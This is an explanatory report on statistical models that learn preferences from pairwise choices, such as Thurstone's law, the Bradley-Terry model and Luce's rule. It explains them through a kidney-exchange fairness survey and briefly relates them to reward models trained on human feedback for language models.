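# Modelling preferences from pairwise choices in fairness and AI alignment research

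## What it means to learn preferences from choices

To learn preferences from pairwise choices, researchers ask someone which of two options is better, repeat this with many pairs and usually many people, and then fit a statistical model that assigns each option a number that a computer program can use. Psychologists and economists developed these models in the twentieth century to study subjects such as perception and consumer choice. Computer scientists now use them to find out what the public considers fair and to train AI systems on human judgments of the systems' output.

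### From a question to a decision

Two people need a kidney, but only one kidney is available. The first person is 30 and had five alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis. The second is 70 and had one drink a month. Neither has any other major health problem. Who should get the kidney?

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put this question and 27 others like it to people they recruited online. Their study concerned kidney exchanges, in which patients with a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors with one another. A computer program arranges the swaps to produce as many transplants as possible. Sometimes several arrangements reach that maximum, and then some patient goes without a kidney because of a detail in how the program searches.

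A survey answer influences that decision in four steps. First, the researchers word the question so that the respondent knows only each patient's age, drinking habits and general health. Second, the respondent picks a patient and the researchers record the pick. Third, the researchers fit a model to everyone's picks, which gives each kind of patient a score, with higher scores for the kinds that respondents favoured. The young heavy drinker scored somewhat higher than the old near-abstainer. Fourth, a decision rule uses the scores. In the version that Freedman and colleagues simulated, the program still maximises the number of transplants and uses the scores only to choose among arrangements that tie.

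The researchers chose the tie-breaking rule themselves because respondents had only compared one patient with another, so their answers gave no guidance on whether one favoured patient should outweigh two others. More generally, the Stanford course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* divides the work into elicitation (whom to ask, and what), learning (which model to fit), aggregation (how to combine different people) and decision (when to follow the result), and argues that each stage involves a choice about whose preferences count. In the kidney study, a single model is fitted to all respondents' answers, so learning and aggregation happen in the same computation and the aggregation is easy to miss.

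### Preference, utility and likelihood

In this literature, a preference is a ranking of one option above another, which doesn't have to reflect what the person wants. The kidney respondents stood to gain nothing from either patient's recovery, and someone asked which of two algorithms is more discriminatory is criticizing the one they pick. "Pairwise choice" covers the answers to all such questions. A utility is a number that a model assigns to an option, with higher numbers for options that people choose more often. Its meaning comes only from the choices it predicts, so a higher utility doesn't necessarily mean more happiness or benefit.

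People disagree with each other, and the same person may answer the same question differently a week later. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which poses forced choices of this kind to language models, gives such inconsistency as a reason to record the probability of choosing one option over another rather than a single fixed ranking. Most models in this field also predict the probability of each answer.

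To see how fitting works, suppose ten people compare patients A and B, and seven choose A. Assume that each of them, independently, chooses A with the same unknown probability p. The probability of this particular run of answers is then

p⁷ × (1 − p)³.

This expression is the likelihood of p when the answers are held fixed and p varies. It is about 0.0010 at p = 0.5, 0.0022 at p = 0.7 and 0.0005 at p = 0.9. The maximum likelihood method chooses the value of p that makes the likelihood largest. Setting the slope of the logarithm of the likelihood to zero gives 7/p = 3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7.

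With only two options, fitting scores by maximum likelihood just recovers the observed share. The method becomes useful when there are many options, because each option's score then has to account for its results against all the others, and usually no set of scores reproduces every observed share exactly. Maximum likelihood gives a rule for choosing the best compromise.

The ten answers are weak evidence, because p = 0.7 makes them only about 2.3 times as probable as a coin toss would. If 70 out of 100 people had chosen A, the estimate would still be 0.7, but the ratio would be about 3,700. We also can't tell from the answers what 0.7 describes. Each of the ten people might choose A seven times in ten, or seven of them might always choose A and three never. With one answer per person, both situations produce the same data, so more data of this kind would not distinguish them.

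### Why researchers ask for comparisons

Few people have a ready answer to "how much is it worth, out of 100, to give this patient a kidney?", and those who give one do not share a scale, so one person's 60 may express the same view as another's 80. Asking people to choose between two patients avoids the need for a scale. It also resembles the actual decision, since a kidney exchange must put one patient ahead of another when it breaks a tie. Comparisons take longer to collect, however, because eight kinds of patient need only eight ratings, while comparing each kind with every other takes 28 questions.

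*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) cites critics who found general questionnaires about values incomplete and insensitive to context. Asking about specific cases can show, for example, that someone who sincerely rates "equality" above "responsibility" on a form still holds a patient's drinking against them when choosing between two patients.

A choice between two patients does not show how strong the preference is. A respondent who finds the patients nearly equal and one who would be appalled to see B chosen both tick A, and their answers are recorded identically. Pooling many answers does not recover this information, because it measures how regularly people choose A. In one study, the top-ranked kind of patient scored more than four times as high as the runner-up, which reflects how rarely anyone passed over the top patient. Freedman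 and colleagues, who ran the study, point out that this does not mean saving the first is four times as important as saving the second.

A choice also doesn't show why someone made it. A participant might vote for the 30-year-old because of the years of life ahead, because they believe younger bodies recover better, or out of sympathy, and these reasons would lead to different answers about other patients. Some researchers therefore collect reasons separately. *Value Preferences Estimation* pairs each choice with the participant's written motivation and uses language-processing software to classify the values behind it.

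Even a clear choice is behaviour, which depends on circumstances as well as on what a person thinks. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* illustrates this with two referees for a scientific conference, one who writes 800 words about a paper and another who writes 400. The first may be more thorough, or may just have a lighter teaching load. A program that treats length as a sign of care will learn mostly from referees who have more time.

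### Two lines of work and three studies

Some researchers ask the public, or the people whom a system affects, what they consider fair. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) covers 39 such empirical studies, which use a wide range of methods. Their coverage is uneven, since 23 took place in the United States and eleven dealt with criminal justice, most prominently with tools that estimate a defendant's risk before trial. Similar studies have since appeared in medicine. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (Telukunta, Rao and colleagues, 2024) uses an online survey to estimate which notions of fairness between groups the public prefers when hospitals place donated kidneys.

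The other line of work trains AI systems on human feedback. Developers show a rater a language model's two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns each answer a utility, and then train the language model to produce answers with high utility. Here the fitted utilities shape everything the system does afterwards, rather than only breaking ties. The IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, observes that most widely used AI systems rest on the explicit or implicit assumption that a system in line with people's preferences is also in line with their values. The institute adds that philosophers and empirical researchers distinguish several types of preference, and that some reflect people's needs better than others.

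Three fairness studies serve as detailed examples below. Freedman and colleagues asked which of two patients should receive a kidney and turned the answers into scores for breaking ties. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked which of two prediction algorithms is more discriminatory, to find out which mathematical definition of fairness best matches each participant's answers. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked how fair it is to use particular facts about a defendant in bail decisions, such as whether the defendant's friends have criminal records.

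These studies use different methods. Freedman's participants compared patients. Srivastava's participants compared algorithms, but the researchers did not fit a separate score for each algorithm. They chose four definitions of fairness in advance and looked for the one that best explained the answers. Grgić-Hlača's participants rated their agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale, for one kind of information at a time, and made no comparisons.

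All three studies use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability, to model how likely a particular answer is. For Freedman and colleagues, the number is the difference between two patients' utilities. For Srivastava and colleagues, it is the difference between two algorithms on a measure of inequality. For Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, it is a weighted sum of a person's opinions about the information in question, such as how relevant or how private it is.

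### Describing judgments and deciding what is right

If 70 percent of respondents give the kidney to the younger patient, that tells us what they chose but does not settle whether the younger patient ought to get it, and neither would a larger sample. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as the distinction between descriptive ethics, which is empirical research into people's moral attitudes, and normative ethics, which creates or evaluates moral standards in order to say what people should do. They place their own study on the descriptive side. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do the same, and contrast their study with earlier work on algorithmic fairness that started from a definition of a fair decision and treated it as already agreed.

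In practice, it is hard to keep describing people's preferences separate from recommending that designers follow them. Srivastava and colleagues also recommend this, arguing that the most appropriate definition of fairness is "the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context". Cooper (2020) criticises this argument in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*. On Cooper's reading, it assumes that people share one idea of fairness and judge it well enough for their opinions to serve as the ground truth for testing a formula. Cooper's counterexample to both assumptions is affirmative action in the United States, which some Americans regard as a remedy for unfairness and others regard as unfair.

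Cooper's criticism that the study assumes a shared idea of fairness is only partly right. Srivastava and colleagues matched each participant to a definition separately and checked for differences between demographic groups, so their analysis allowed for disagreement. The assumption is made later, when someone has to choose one definition for a whole hospital or court system and picks the most popular. Cooper's other criticism is more serious because nobody could answer it using the study's data.

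Inferring what we should do from what most people judge right requires an extra premise, and this literature offers at least two. One is that people's judgments are noisy estimates of a moral truth, so pooling many of them cancels the errors. Freedman and colleagues hint at this view when they relate their method to research that treats voting as statistical estimation of an underlying truth. The other is that people who must live with a decision are entitled to a say in it, whether or not they are right. Srivastava and colleagues lean toward this view when they say they consult the public because algorithmic predictions affect people's lives.

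The two premises fail in different circumstances. Pooling removes errors only when they differ from person to person, so averaging does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share. Freedman and colleagues give racial and gender bias as an example. As a partial remedy, they left race out of the patient descriptions, because most people in an earlier survey had not considered it an acceptable ground for priority. An argument from entitlement depends on who answered. None of the three studies targeted kidney patients or criminal defendants, and all three recruited at least some participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Freedman and colleagues therefore call their study a proof of concept and write that a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff.

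Involving people can go well beyond surveying them. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, examine the move from structured preference elicitation, where respondents answer researchers' questions, to participatory design, where people without technical training help shape the system itself. They review the literature and compare several existing methods to derive ten axes for evaluating participation. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) cites their paper, among other work, as showing little evidence of equitable partnerships with participants in such projects.

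The kidney study shows why a single yes or no would be a poor measure. Its respondents had more influence than most, since an earlier group of them proposed the patient attributes, but they had no influence over whether an exchange should rank patients by such attributes at all. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a case study of algorithms that assign students to schools, accepts individual preferences as a useful signal but argues that participation built on them alone may hold back progress towards social justice. A parent who ranks a list of schools cannot use the ranking to ask for a better school nearby.

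## From differences in value to probabilities of choice

Most models of pairwise choice turn utilities into probabilities by assuming that each option has a fixed utility for the person choosing, that random noise raises or lowers this utility at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. These are called random utility models. The noise stands for whatever the researcher can't see, such as a passing mood or a detail the respondent happened to notice.

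In symbols, the person picks A over B when

u_A + ε_A > u_B + ε_B,

where u is the utility and ε is the noise. Moving the terms around gives ε_B − ε_A < u_A − u_B. A's chance of winning therefore depends only on the gap between the two utilities and on how the difference between the two noise terms varies. To get an actual number we have to choose a probability distribution for the noise.

### Normal noise

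The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples twice may prefer a different one each time. He concluded that a sample makes a range of impressions on an observer, scattered around a most common one, whose position on the scale serves as the sample's utility. He spaced the scale so that these impressions would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct" but kept it because the resulting values agreed closely with experimental data.

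Thurstone's law is

S_1 − S_2 = x_12 × √(σ_1² + σ_2² − 2rσ_1σ_2).

S_1 and S_2 are the positions of the two options, and σ_1 and σ_2 measure how much impressions of each option vary. x_12 is the share of judgments in favour of option 1, converted into standard deviations of the bell curve: 0 for 50 percent, 0.52 for 70 percent and 1.28 for 90 percent. The correlation r measures how impressions of the two options vary together. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both options, which makes r positive, while an unusually good option may make the other look worse, which makes r negative.

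If every pair has its own r, the equations always contain more unknowns than data. Thurstone therefore described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, all options have the same scatter and the impressions are uncorrelated. The gap between two options is then 1.41 × x_12, in units of the common scatter, so a 70 percent share corresponds to a gap of 0.74.

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling". It assumes that all options have the same scatter, and it can misestimate the distance between them when they don't. Suppose patient A sits one unit above patient B and both have a scatter of 1. Respondents will choose A 76 percent of the time. If they read B's description in very different ways, so that B's scatter is 3, they will choose A only 62 percent of the time, although the patients are still one unit apart. A researcher who fits Case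 V to those answers will place the patients 0.45 apart instead of 1. Most later models, including the ones below, keep the assumption of equal scatter.

### Gumbel noise and the Bradley-Terry model

Normal noise leads to an integral with no simple formula, but noise from a Gumbel distribution leads to a very simple formula. The Gumbel distribution is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right, and a draw from it falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Older papers use other names for it. The economist Daniel McFadden called it Weibull in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), and Yellott called it double exponential in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977).

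Give each option independent Gumbel noise and write p_A for e^(u_A) and p_B for e^(u_B). Suppose A's total comes out at some value t. B's total is lower than t with probability exp(−p_B e^(−t)). The probability density of A's total at t is p_A e^(−t) exp(−p_A e^(−t)). To find A's chance of winning, multiply the two expressions and integrate over every possible t. Substituting s = e^(−t) simplifies the integral to

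∫₀^∞ p_A e^(−(p_A + p_B)s) ds = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each option's score equal to e raised to its utility. Dividing the top and bottom by p_A gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))), the logistic function of the utility difference. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, works through this calculation for economists. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use the same Gumbel assumption to explain how developers learn a reward model from raters' choices.

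The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model in 1952 without relying on a theory of noise. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) describes it as a heuristic extension of the coin-toss model for two items to experiments with more items, such as taste tests, where no natural measuring scale exists. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the formula for chess players in 1929. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the more notable derivations and adds a new one, in which the formula is the simplest model that satisfies plausible constraints. The model's simplicity and long history are good reasons to try it first, but they aren't evidence that people choose this way.

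The choice between normal and Gumbel noise makes little difference for pairs. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 84.5 percent of the time, and Thurstone's Case V predicts 85.3 percent. The difference matters more when preferences are lopsided. If both 70 percent figures are raised to 90, C beats A in 1.2 percent of choices under Bradley-Terry and 0.5 percent under Case V. Bradley cites a comparison of the two models on typewriter carbon papers, which also found very similar results.

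Yellott proved that some other noise distributions give exactly the same predictions for pairs as the Gumbel, so no amount of pairwise data could show that the noise in people's choices is Gumbel. But once people also choose among three options, the Gumbel is the only distribution of independent noise that gives the extended form of the formula.

### What the answers leave open

Adding 10 to every utility changes none of the differences, so it changes none of the predicted choices. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Bradley makes the scores p add up to 1. Thurstone takes one specimen as the zero point and its scatter as the unit. For language models, Zeng and colleagues note that the reward function is unique only if the reward of some reference answer is known.

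The units are arbitrary as well. With a noise scale s, the probability that A wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/s)),

and only the ratio of the utility difference to s appears in it. A difference of 1 gives A a probability of 0.73 when s = 1 and 0.88 when s = 0.5. A difference of 2 with s = 1 also gives 0.88. Software normally sets s to 1 and folds everything into the utilities, which is harmless until someone compares two fits. Suppose surgeons and members of the public both answer the kidney questions, and the gap between two patients comes out twice as large for the surgeons. The surgeons may care twice as much about whatever separates the patients, or they may just answer more consistently. Neither the utilities nor the noise scale is identifiable separately from these choices.

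The model learns distances between options only from people's inconsistency. If someone always chose the option with the higher utility, we would learn only the order of the options, because any utilities that preserve this order would fit the choices equally well. Krishnamurthy (2025) makes this point about estimating utilities in general in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. The model infers that two options are close if people often choose the one with lower utility, and far apart if they rarely do. This works only if people choose inconsistently because the options are close. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, look for the strength of a preference outside the choice itself, for example in how quickly a person answers. They compare speeds only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person,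 since some people are slower than others.

### What the formula assumes about people

Without a theory, a researcher would have to estimate a separate probability for each of the 28 pairs in the kidney study. The Bradley-Terry model needs only seven free numbers for the eight kinds of patient, because the eighth score follows from the convention. The model can also predict choices between options that nobody has compared. In one of Bradley's examples, consumers made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but nobody compared version 3 with version 4. The fitted scores for those versions, 0.229 and 0.143, imply that consumers would choose version 3 over version 4 in 62 percent of comparisons. This prediction is reliable only if people's choices satisfy the model's assumptions.

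The model gives each option one stable utility, shared by everyone whose answers go into the fit. If people's utilities differ, pooling their answers can hide the disagreement, as it did in Bradley and Terry's own early data. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, making thirty comparisons in all. One judge put diet 1 far behind the others, with a score of 0.05 against 0.47 for each of them. The other put it first, with 0.53. In the pooled fit, diet 1 scored 0.25, and the test for differences between diets found almost none. A separate test showed that the judges disagreed by more than chance would easily explain. Thurstone had already warned that the normal distribution is a safe assumption for a group only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices".

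A random utility model can still apply when people disagree. McFadden points out that one person who draws a new utility for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different fixed utilities who each choose once. The noise can therefore represent differences between people, provided that those differences roughly follow the distribution the model assumes. They usually don't when people are split into two camps with opposite views.

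The model also assumes that people make more errors when two options are close in utility, and that nothing else about a pair affects the error rate. If respondents split evenly between a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old who hardly drinks, making the first patient a month younger will barely change the split. The formula then implies that the two versions of the young patient have almost the same utility, so respondents choosing between them would also split almost evenly. But the two versions differ only by a month of age, and many people might reliably pick the younger one. McFadden, drawing on the psychologist Amos Tversky, shows that this problem affects any model that gives each option a single number and ignores how similar the options are.

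The formula assumes that the order of presentation makes no difference, so it is wrong as it stands if A wins more often when it comes first on the page. Researchers usually show each pair in both orders and hope that the effect cancels, but Bradley observes that it does not cancel exactly under models that include an order effect. Suppose A would win 70 percent of the time without an order effect, and coming first triples an option's odds. A then wins 87.5 percent of the time from first place and 43.8 percent from second. The average is 65.6 percent, so even a balanced survey makes the preference look weaker than it is. Adding the order effect to the model as an extra number solves the problem, as long as the effect is the same for every pair.

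Answers must also be independent, with fresh noise for each one. If a respondent decides after three questions to always favour the younger patient, the remaining 25 answers mostly repeat that one decision. The likelihood formula still counts them as 25 separate pieces of evidence, so the researcher will be too confident in the scores.

Finally, the basic model doesn't allow ties, so people who can't choose between two patients have to guess. Bradley describes two extensions that allow ties. In one, respondents declare a tie when the difference is too small for them to notice. In the other, ties are most likely when the two scores are equal and become less likely as the difference grows. The two give very similar results in practice. In both, a tie counts as evidence that the options have similar scores, which would be misleading for a respondent who ticks "no preference" because they believe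 nobody should rank patients by how much they drink.

### The cycle condition

Researchers can check part of this without knowing anyone's utilities. The log-odds of a choice is the natural logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. In the Bradley-Terry model it equals u_A − u_B. Go around a loop from A to B to C and back to A, adding the log-odds at each step, and the total is

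(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C) + (u_C − u_A) = 0.

Every utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero whatever the utilities are.

A 70 percent win has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If A beats B and B beats C, each 70 percent of the time, the log-odds of A against C must be about 1.69, which gives the earlier prediction of 84.5 percent. If C instead beats A 70 percent of the time, the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.54, which no set of scores can produce.

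The software will still return scores. If each pair has the same number of comparisons, every option wins as often as it loses, so maximum likelihood gives all three the same score and the fitted model predicts a 50-50 split on every pair. Anyone who looks only at the scores will report that people are indifferent, although respondents had a clear favourite in each of the three pairs.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) express the condition using multiplication in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. The chance of choosing A over B, then B over C, then C over A must equal the chance of the three opposite choices. In the 70 percent loop, those chances are 0.343 and 0.027, so they violate the condition. The model allows people to choose in circles only if they are equally likely to go in either direction.

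More ordinary answers can also fail the test. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70 percent of the time. These answers give a consistent ranking, with A first and C last, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.85 instead of 0. Whether a researcher would notice depends on the amount of data. With 10 answers per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 1.2, so 0.85 could easily arise by chance. With 100 per pair, the standard error falls to about 0.38, and a sum of 0.85 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

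Bradley's test of fit checks all the loops in a data set together. For the four versions of the product, deviations as large as the observed ones would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Bradley reports that the model usually fits data from food technology and consumer testing. When the model fails, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, and people may be judging that characteristic whenever the item comes up. The model may not fit as well for patients or answers from a language model, which differ in many more ways than batches of the same food do.

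A good fit is also no evidence for the model if the survey contained no loops. Suppose a survey compares each of seven kinds of patient only with an eighth. Researchers can then choose seven scores that match the seven observed shares exactly, whatever the respondents chose. To test the model, researchers therefore need to include loops, even when they could estimate every score without them. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that if the comparisons fall into unconnected groups, researchers can't use the data to relate the utilities in one group to those in another.

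### From pairs to larger menus

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the formula to any number of options. The probability of choosing option i from a menu is its score divided by the sum of all the scores on the menu:

p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n).

In terms of utilities, the probability of choosing option i is e^(u_i) divided by the sum of e^(u_j) over all options on the menu. Computer scientists call this function the softmax. If coffee, tea and milk have scores, e^(u), of 3, 2 and 1, people choose them 50, 33 and 17 percent of the time.

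Luce derived the formula by requiring that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options are added, a condition now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the odds of choosing coffee over tea are 3 to 2, they remain 3 to 2 when milk is also offered. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974, brought the model into economics as a way of analysing choices between options with measured attributes. McFadden also connected the model to random utility by showing that independent, identically distributed noise produces Luce's formula if and only if the noise is Gumbel.

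The economist Gérard Debreu had already raised an objection to Luce's formula in 1960. In its best-known version, commuters split evenly between a train and a red bus, and then the bus company paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still take the train, with a quarter on each kind of bus. But people split evenly on each pair, so all three options have equal scores, and the formula predicts that the train's share will fall from a half to a third.

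The error comes from the independent noise. The blue bus gets its own random draw, so the buses have two chances of a high draw and the train has one. In reality, whatever makes a commuter favour the bus that morning, such as heavy luggage or a stop close to home, applies equally to both colours. In Yellott's example, someone choosing one drink from a coffee, a tea and a milk should be just as likely to take coffee if there are ten identical cups of each. Luce's formula gives this result because every drink gains the same number of copies. If only coffee gains extra cups, its predicted share rises with each one.

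None of this shows up in pairwise data. The commuters' answers satisfy the cycle condition exactly, since all the log-odds are zero, and the requirement itself places no restriction on the data when every menu has two options. A researcher can run every available check on the pairs and still badly mispredict choices from the larger menu.

How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. If a designer only wants to know which of two patients the public would favour, there is no third option to consider. It matters when the scores are used to predict how often people would choose each item on a longer list. Suppose a language model writes four answers to a request, three of them near copies, and people split evenly on every pair. The softmax predicts that the three copies will together attract 75 percent of choices, when half would be a better guess. *Learning Correlated Reward Models*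 (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem. With independent noise, a person's choice of one option gives no information about how much they like a similar one. For example, evidence that a commuter likes the red bus doesn't raise the model's estimate of how much they like the blue one.

The obvious fix is to let similar options share some of their noise, as Thurstone's correlation r already allowed. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) did this with correlated normal noise, and called independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". Another fix is mixed logit, which averages the logistic model over people with different utilities. Both need data that can reveal which options belong together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that, for models with correlated normal noise, no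 number of pairwise comparisons can provide this information. In the bus example, an even split on all three pairs is consistent with people choosing equally among the three options when offered all of them, but also with half choosing the train and a quarter choosing each bus. Asking people to pick the best of three distinguishes the two cases, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that such questions are enough to recover the correlations.

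## Scoring patients for kidney exchange

The kidney study uses the simplest form of the Bradley-Terry model and produces only eight scores, so a reader can check most of the calculations with a calculator. In the United States, a committee sets the weights that guide the national exchange's program. These weights depend on factors such as which hospital registered a patient and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues describe such weights as ad hoc and tried to derive weights from people's judgments instead.

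### Choosing the patients

The researchers first had 100 people read a short description of the kidney waiting list, then name four attributes that a policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. Health problems that people tend to see as within a patient's control, such as those due to diet or drug use, came up 53 and 5 times, and other health problems unrelated to the kidneys 44 and 9 times. Having dependents came next, at 18 and 5, and the researchers kept only the three categories above it.

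These counts show what came to mind in a survey about medicine. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its total. Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 of the 100 might have said yes if asked directly whether a criminal record should matter, although only nine thought of it unprompted. A differently worded first survey could have produced different patients to compare, and careful statistics later would not correct for that.

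The researchers then gave each of the three attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs of the eight resulting kinds of patient, which gave 8,092 choices. They took seven minutes on average, or at most about 15 seconds per choice, and the fastest finished in a minute and a half.

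Only nine of the 28 pairs involve a trade-off. In the other 19, one patient does at least as well as the other on all three attributes, so anyone who favours youth, light drinking and good health can choose without weighing one attribute against another. Only the nine give direct evidence of how people weigh, for example, age against drinking. The model also uses the other 19, on the assumption that a difference matters more if people act on it more consistently.

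### Fitting scores to wins

Freedman and colleagues explain the fitting with an invented example. One hundred people compare each pair among three patients. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. With a's score set to 1.00, the fitted scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The model predicts that a beats b 64 percent of the time and c 71 percent, and that b beats c 59 percent, so each prediction is off by about one percentage point.

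No other scores would remove all three errors. To match a's 63 wins over b, a's score must be 63/37 = 1.70 times b's. To match b's 58 wins over c, b's score must be 58/42 = 1.38 times c's. Multiplying these ratios makes a's score 2.35 times c's, so a should beat c about 70 times. But a beat c 72 times, which requires a ratio of 72/28 = 2.57. Only relative scores matter, so fixing a's score at 1.00 leaves two free numbers, and two of the observed shares determine both. Lowering a's score would improve the prediction for a against b but worsen the one for a against c. The mismatch in this example is no cause for concern, because the sum of the log-odds around the loop differs from zero by only 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.37.

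Maximum likelihood settles the conflict with a simple rule. Write W_i for the number of comparisons that patient i won and n_ij for the number of times people compared i with j. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to i's utility is

W_i − Σ_j n_ij × p_i / (p_i + p_j).

The sum is the number of wins the model predicts for patient i. The slope is zero at the maximum, so with the fitted scores, each patient's predicted wins equal their actual wins. Patient a won 63 + 72 = 135 comparisons, and the fitted scores predict 100/1.57 + 100/1.40, or about 135.

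The fit therefore uses only each patient's total wins from the answers. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* lists this property as one possible reason to adopt the model, since someone who thinks total wins should contain all the relevant information will arrive at the Bradley–Terry formula. When everyone answers every question, as in the kidney study, the property also means that patients rank in the same order by score as by total wins.

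The table gives the results for the real survey. "Direct" scores come from fitting a separate number for each kind of patient, while "attribute-based" scores come from fitting one number for each attribute.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Direct score | Attribute-based score (rows corrected, see below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
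| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

For the 30-year-old heavy drinker and the 70-year-old who hardly drinks, the direct scores imply that people choose the younger patient 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) = 60 percent of the time. This fairly even split is not apparent from a single score for each patient. Freedman (2020) later re-analysed the same answers in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* to model how respondents differ.

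We can't use the win rates to test whether the Bradley-Terry model suits these data, because the fitting rule makes the direct scores reproduce all eight rates whatever people chose. Testing the model would require separate results for each of the 28 pairs, but the published tables combine these into one rate per patient.

### Scoring attributes instead of patients

Direct scoring treats the eight kinds of patient as unrelated items, while the attribute-based fit assumes that a patient's utility is a weighted sum of their attributes. Freedman and colleagues write that the score is a linear function of the attributes, but they used the statistics package BradleyTerry2, whose manual, *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), applies the linear formula to the logarithm of the score. In this report's terms, each attribute adds to the utility and so multiplies the score.

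The published table of attribute-based scores appears to contain a mistake. Its rows list the patients from most to least popular, but the numbers in this column seem to follow the researchers' own numbering of the profiles, from 1 to 8. As printed, heavy drinking multiplies a healthy young patient's score by 0.291 and cancer multiplies it by 0.132. A young patient with both should then score 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038, but the printed figure is 0.089. Put the column in numerical order and the multipliers become

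- 0.132 for frequent drinking,
- 0.291 for cancer,
- 0.089 for being 70.

Every other score is then the product of the multipliers that apply to that patient. For a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, the product is 0.089 × 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.0034, which matches the printed score.

This reading is an inference from the arithmetic, but the survey results support it. With these multipliers, the model predicts that 30-year-olds win 84 percent of their comparisons with 70-year-olds, and the observed win rates imply the same figure. The correction also shows that the two methods rank the patients in the same order, although the printed labels suggest otherwise. The mistake doesn't affect the simulations, which used the direct scores.

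Taking logarithms gives the utility

u = −2.42 × (aged 70) − 2.03 × (frequent drinking) − 1.23 × (cancer),

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Being 70 counts against a patient more than heavy drinking does, but less than heavy drinking and cancer together, which add up to −3.26. This is why a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks ranks above a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer. Freedman and colleagues conclude that respondents gave more weight to health behaviour than to general health, and warn that this may not hold for other examples of each, such as drinking soda or a cancer that is not in remission.

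The weighted sum requires each attribute to have the same effect whatever the patient's other attributes are. The direct scores don't have this requirement, so we can use them to test whether it holds. Among young light drinkers, cancer multiplies the direct score by 0.236. Among young heavy drinkers, it multiplies the score by 0.346 (0.036/0.103, calculated before rounding). The next table shows each drawback's multiplier for each combination of the patient's other two attributes.

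| Drawback | Other two favourable | One of the other two unfavourable | Other two unfavourable | Attribute-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.236 | 0.346 or 0.344 | 0.244 | 0.291 |
| Frequent drinking | 0.103 | 0.151 or 0.162 | 0.115 | 0.132 |
| Aged 70 | 0.070 | 0.102 or 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.089 |

In all three rows, a drawback lowers the score more when the patient's other two attributes are both good or both bad than when one is good and the other bad. Perhaps people choose more consistently when one of the patients has no drawbacks or all three, because such patients stand out. The published table gives no standard errors, so it's hard to say how much of the pattern is due to chance.

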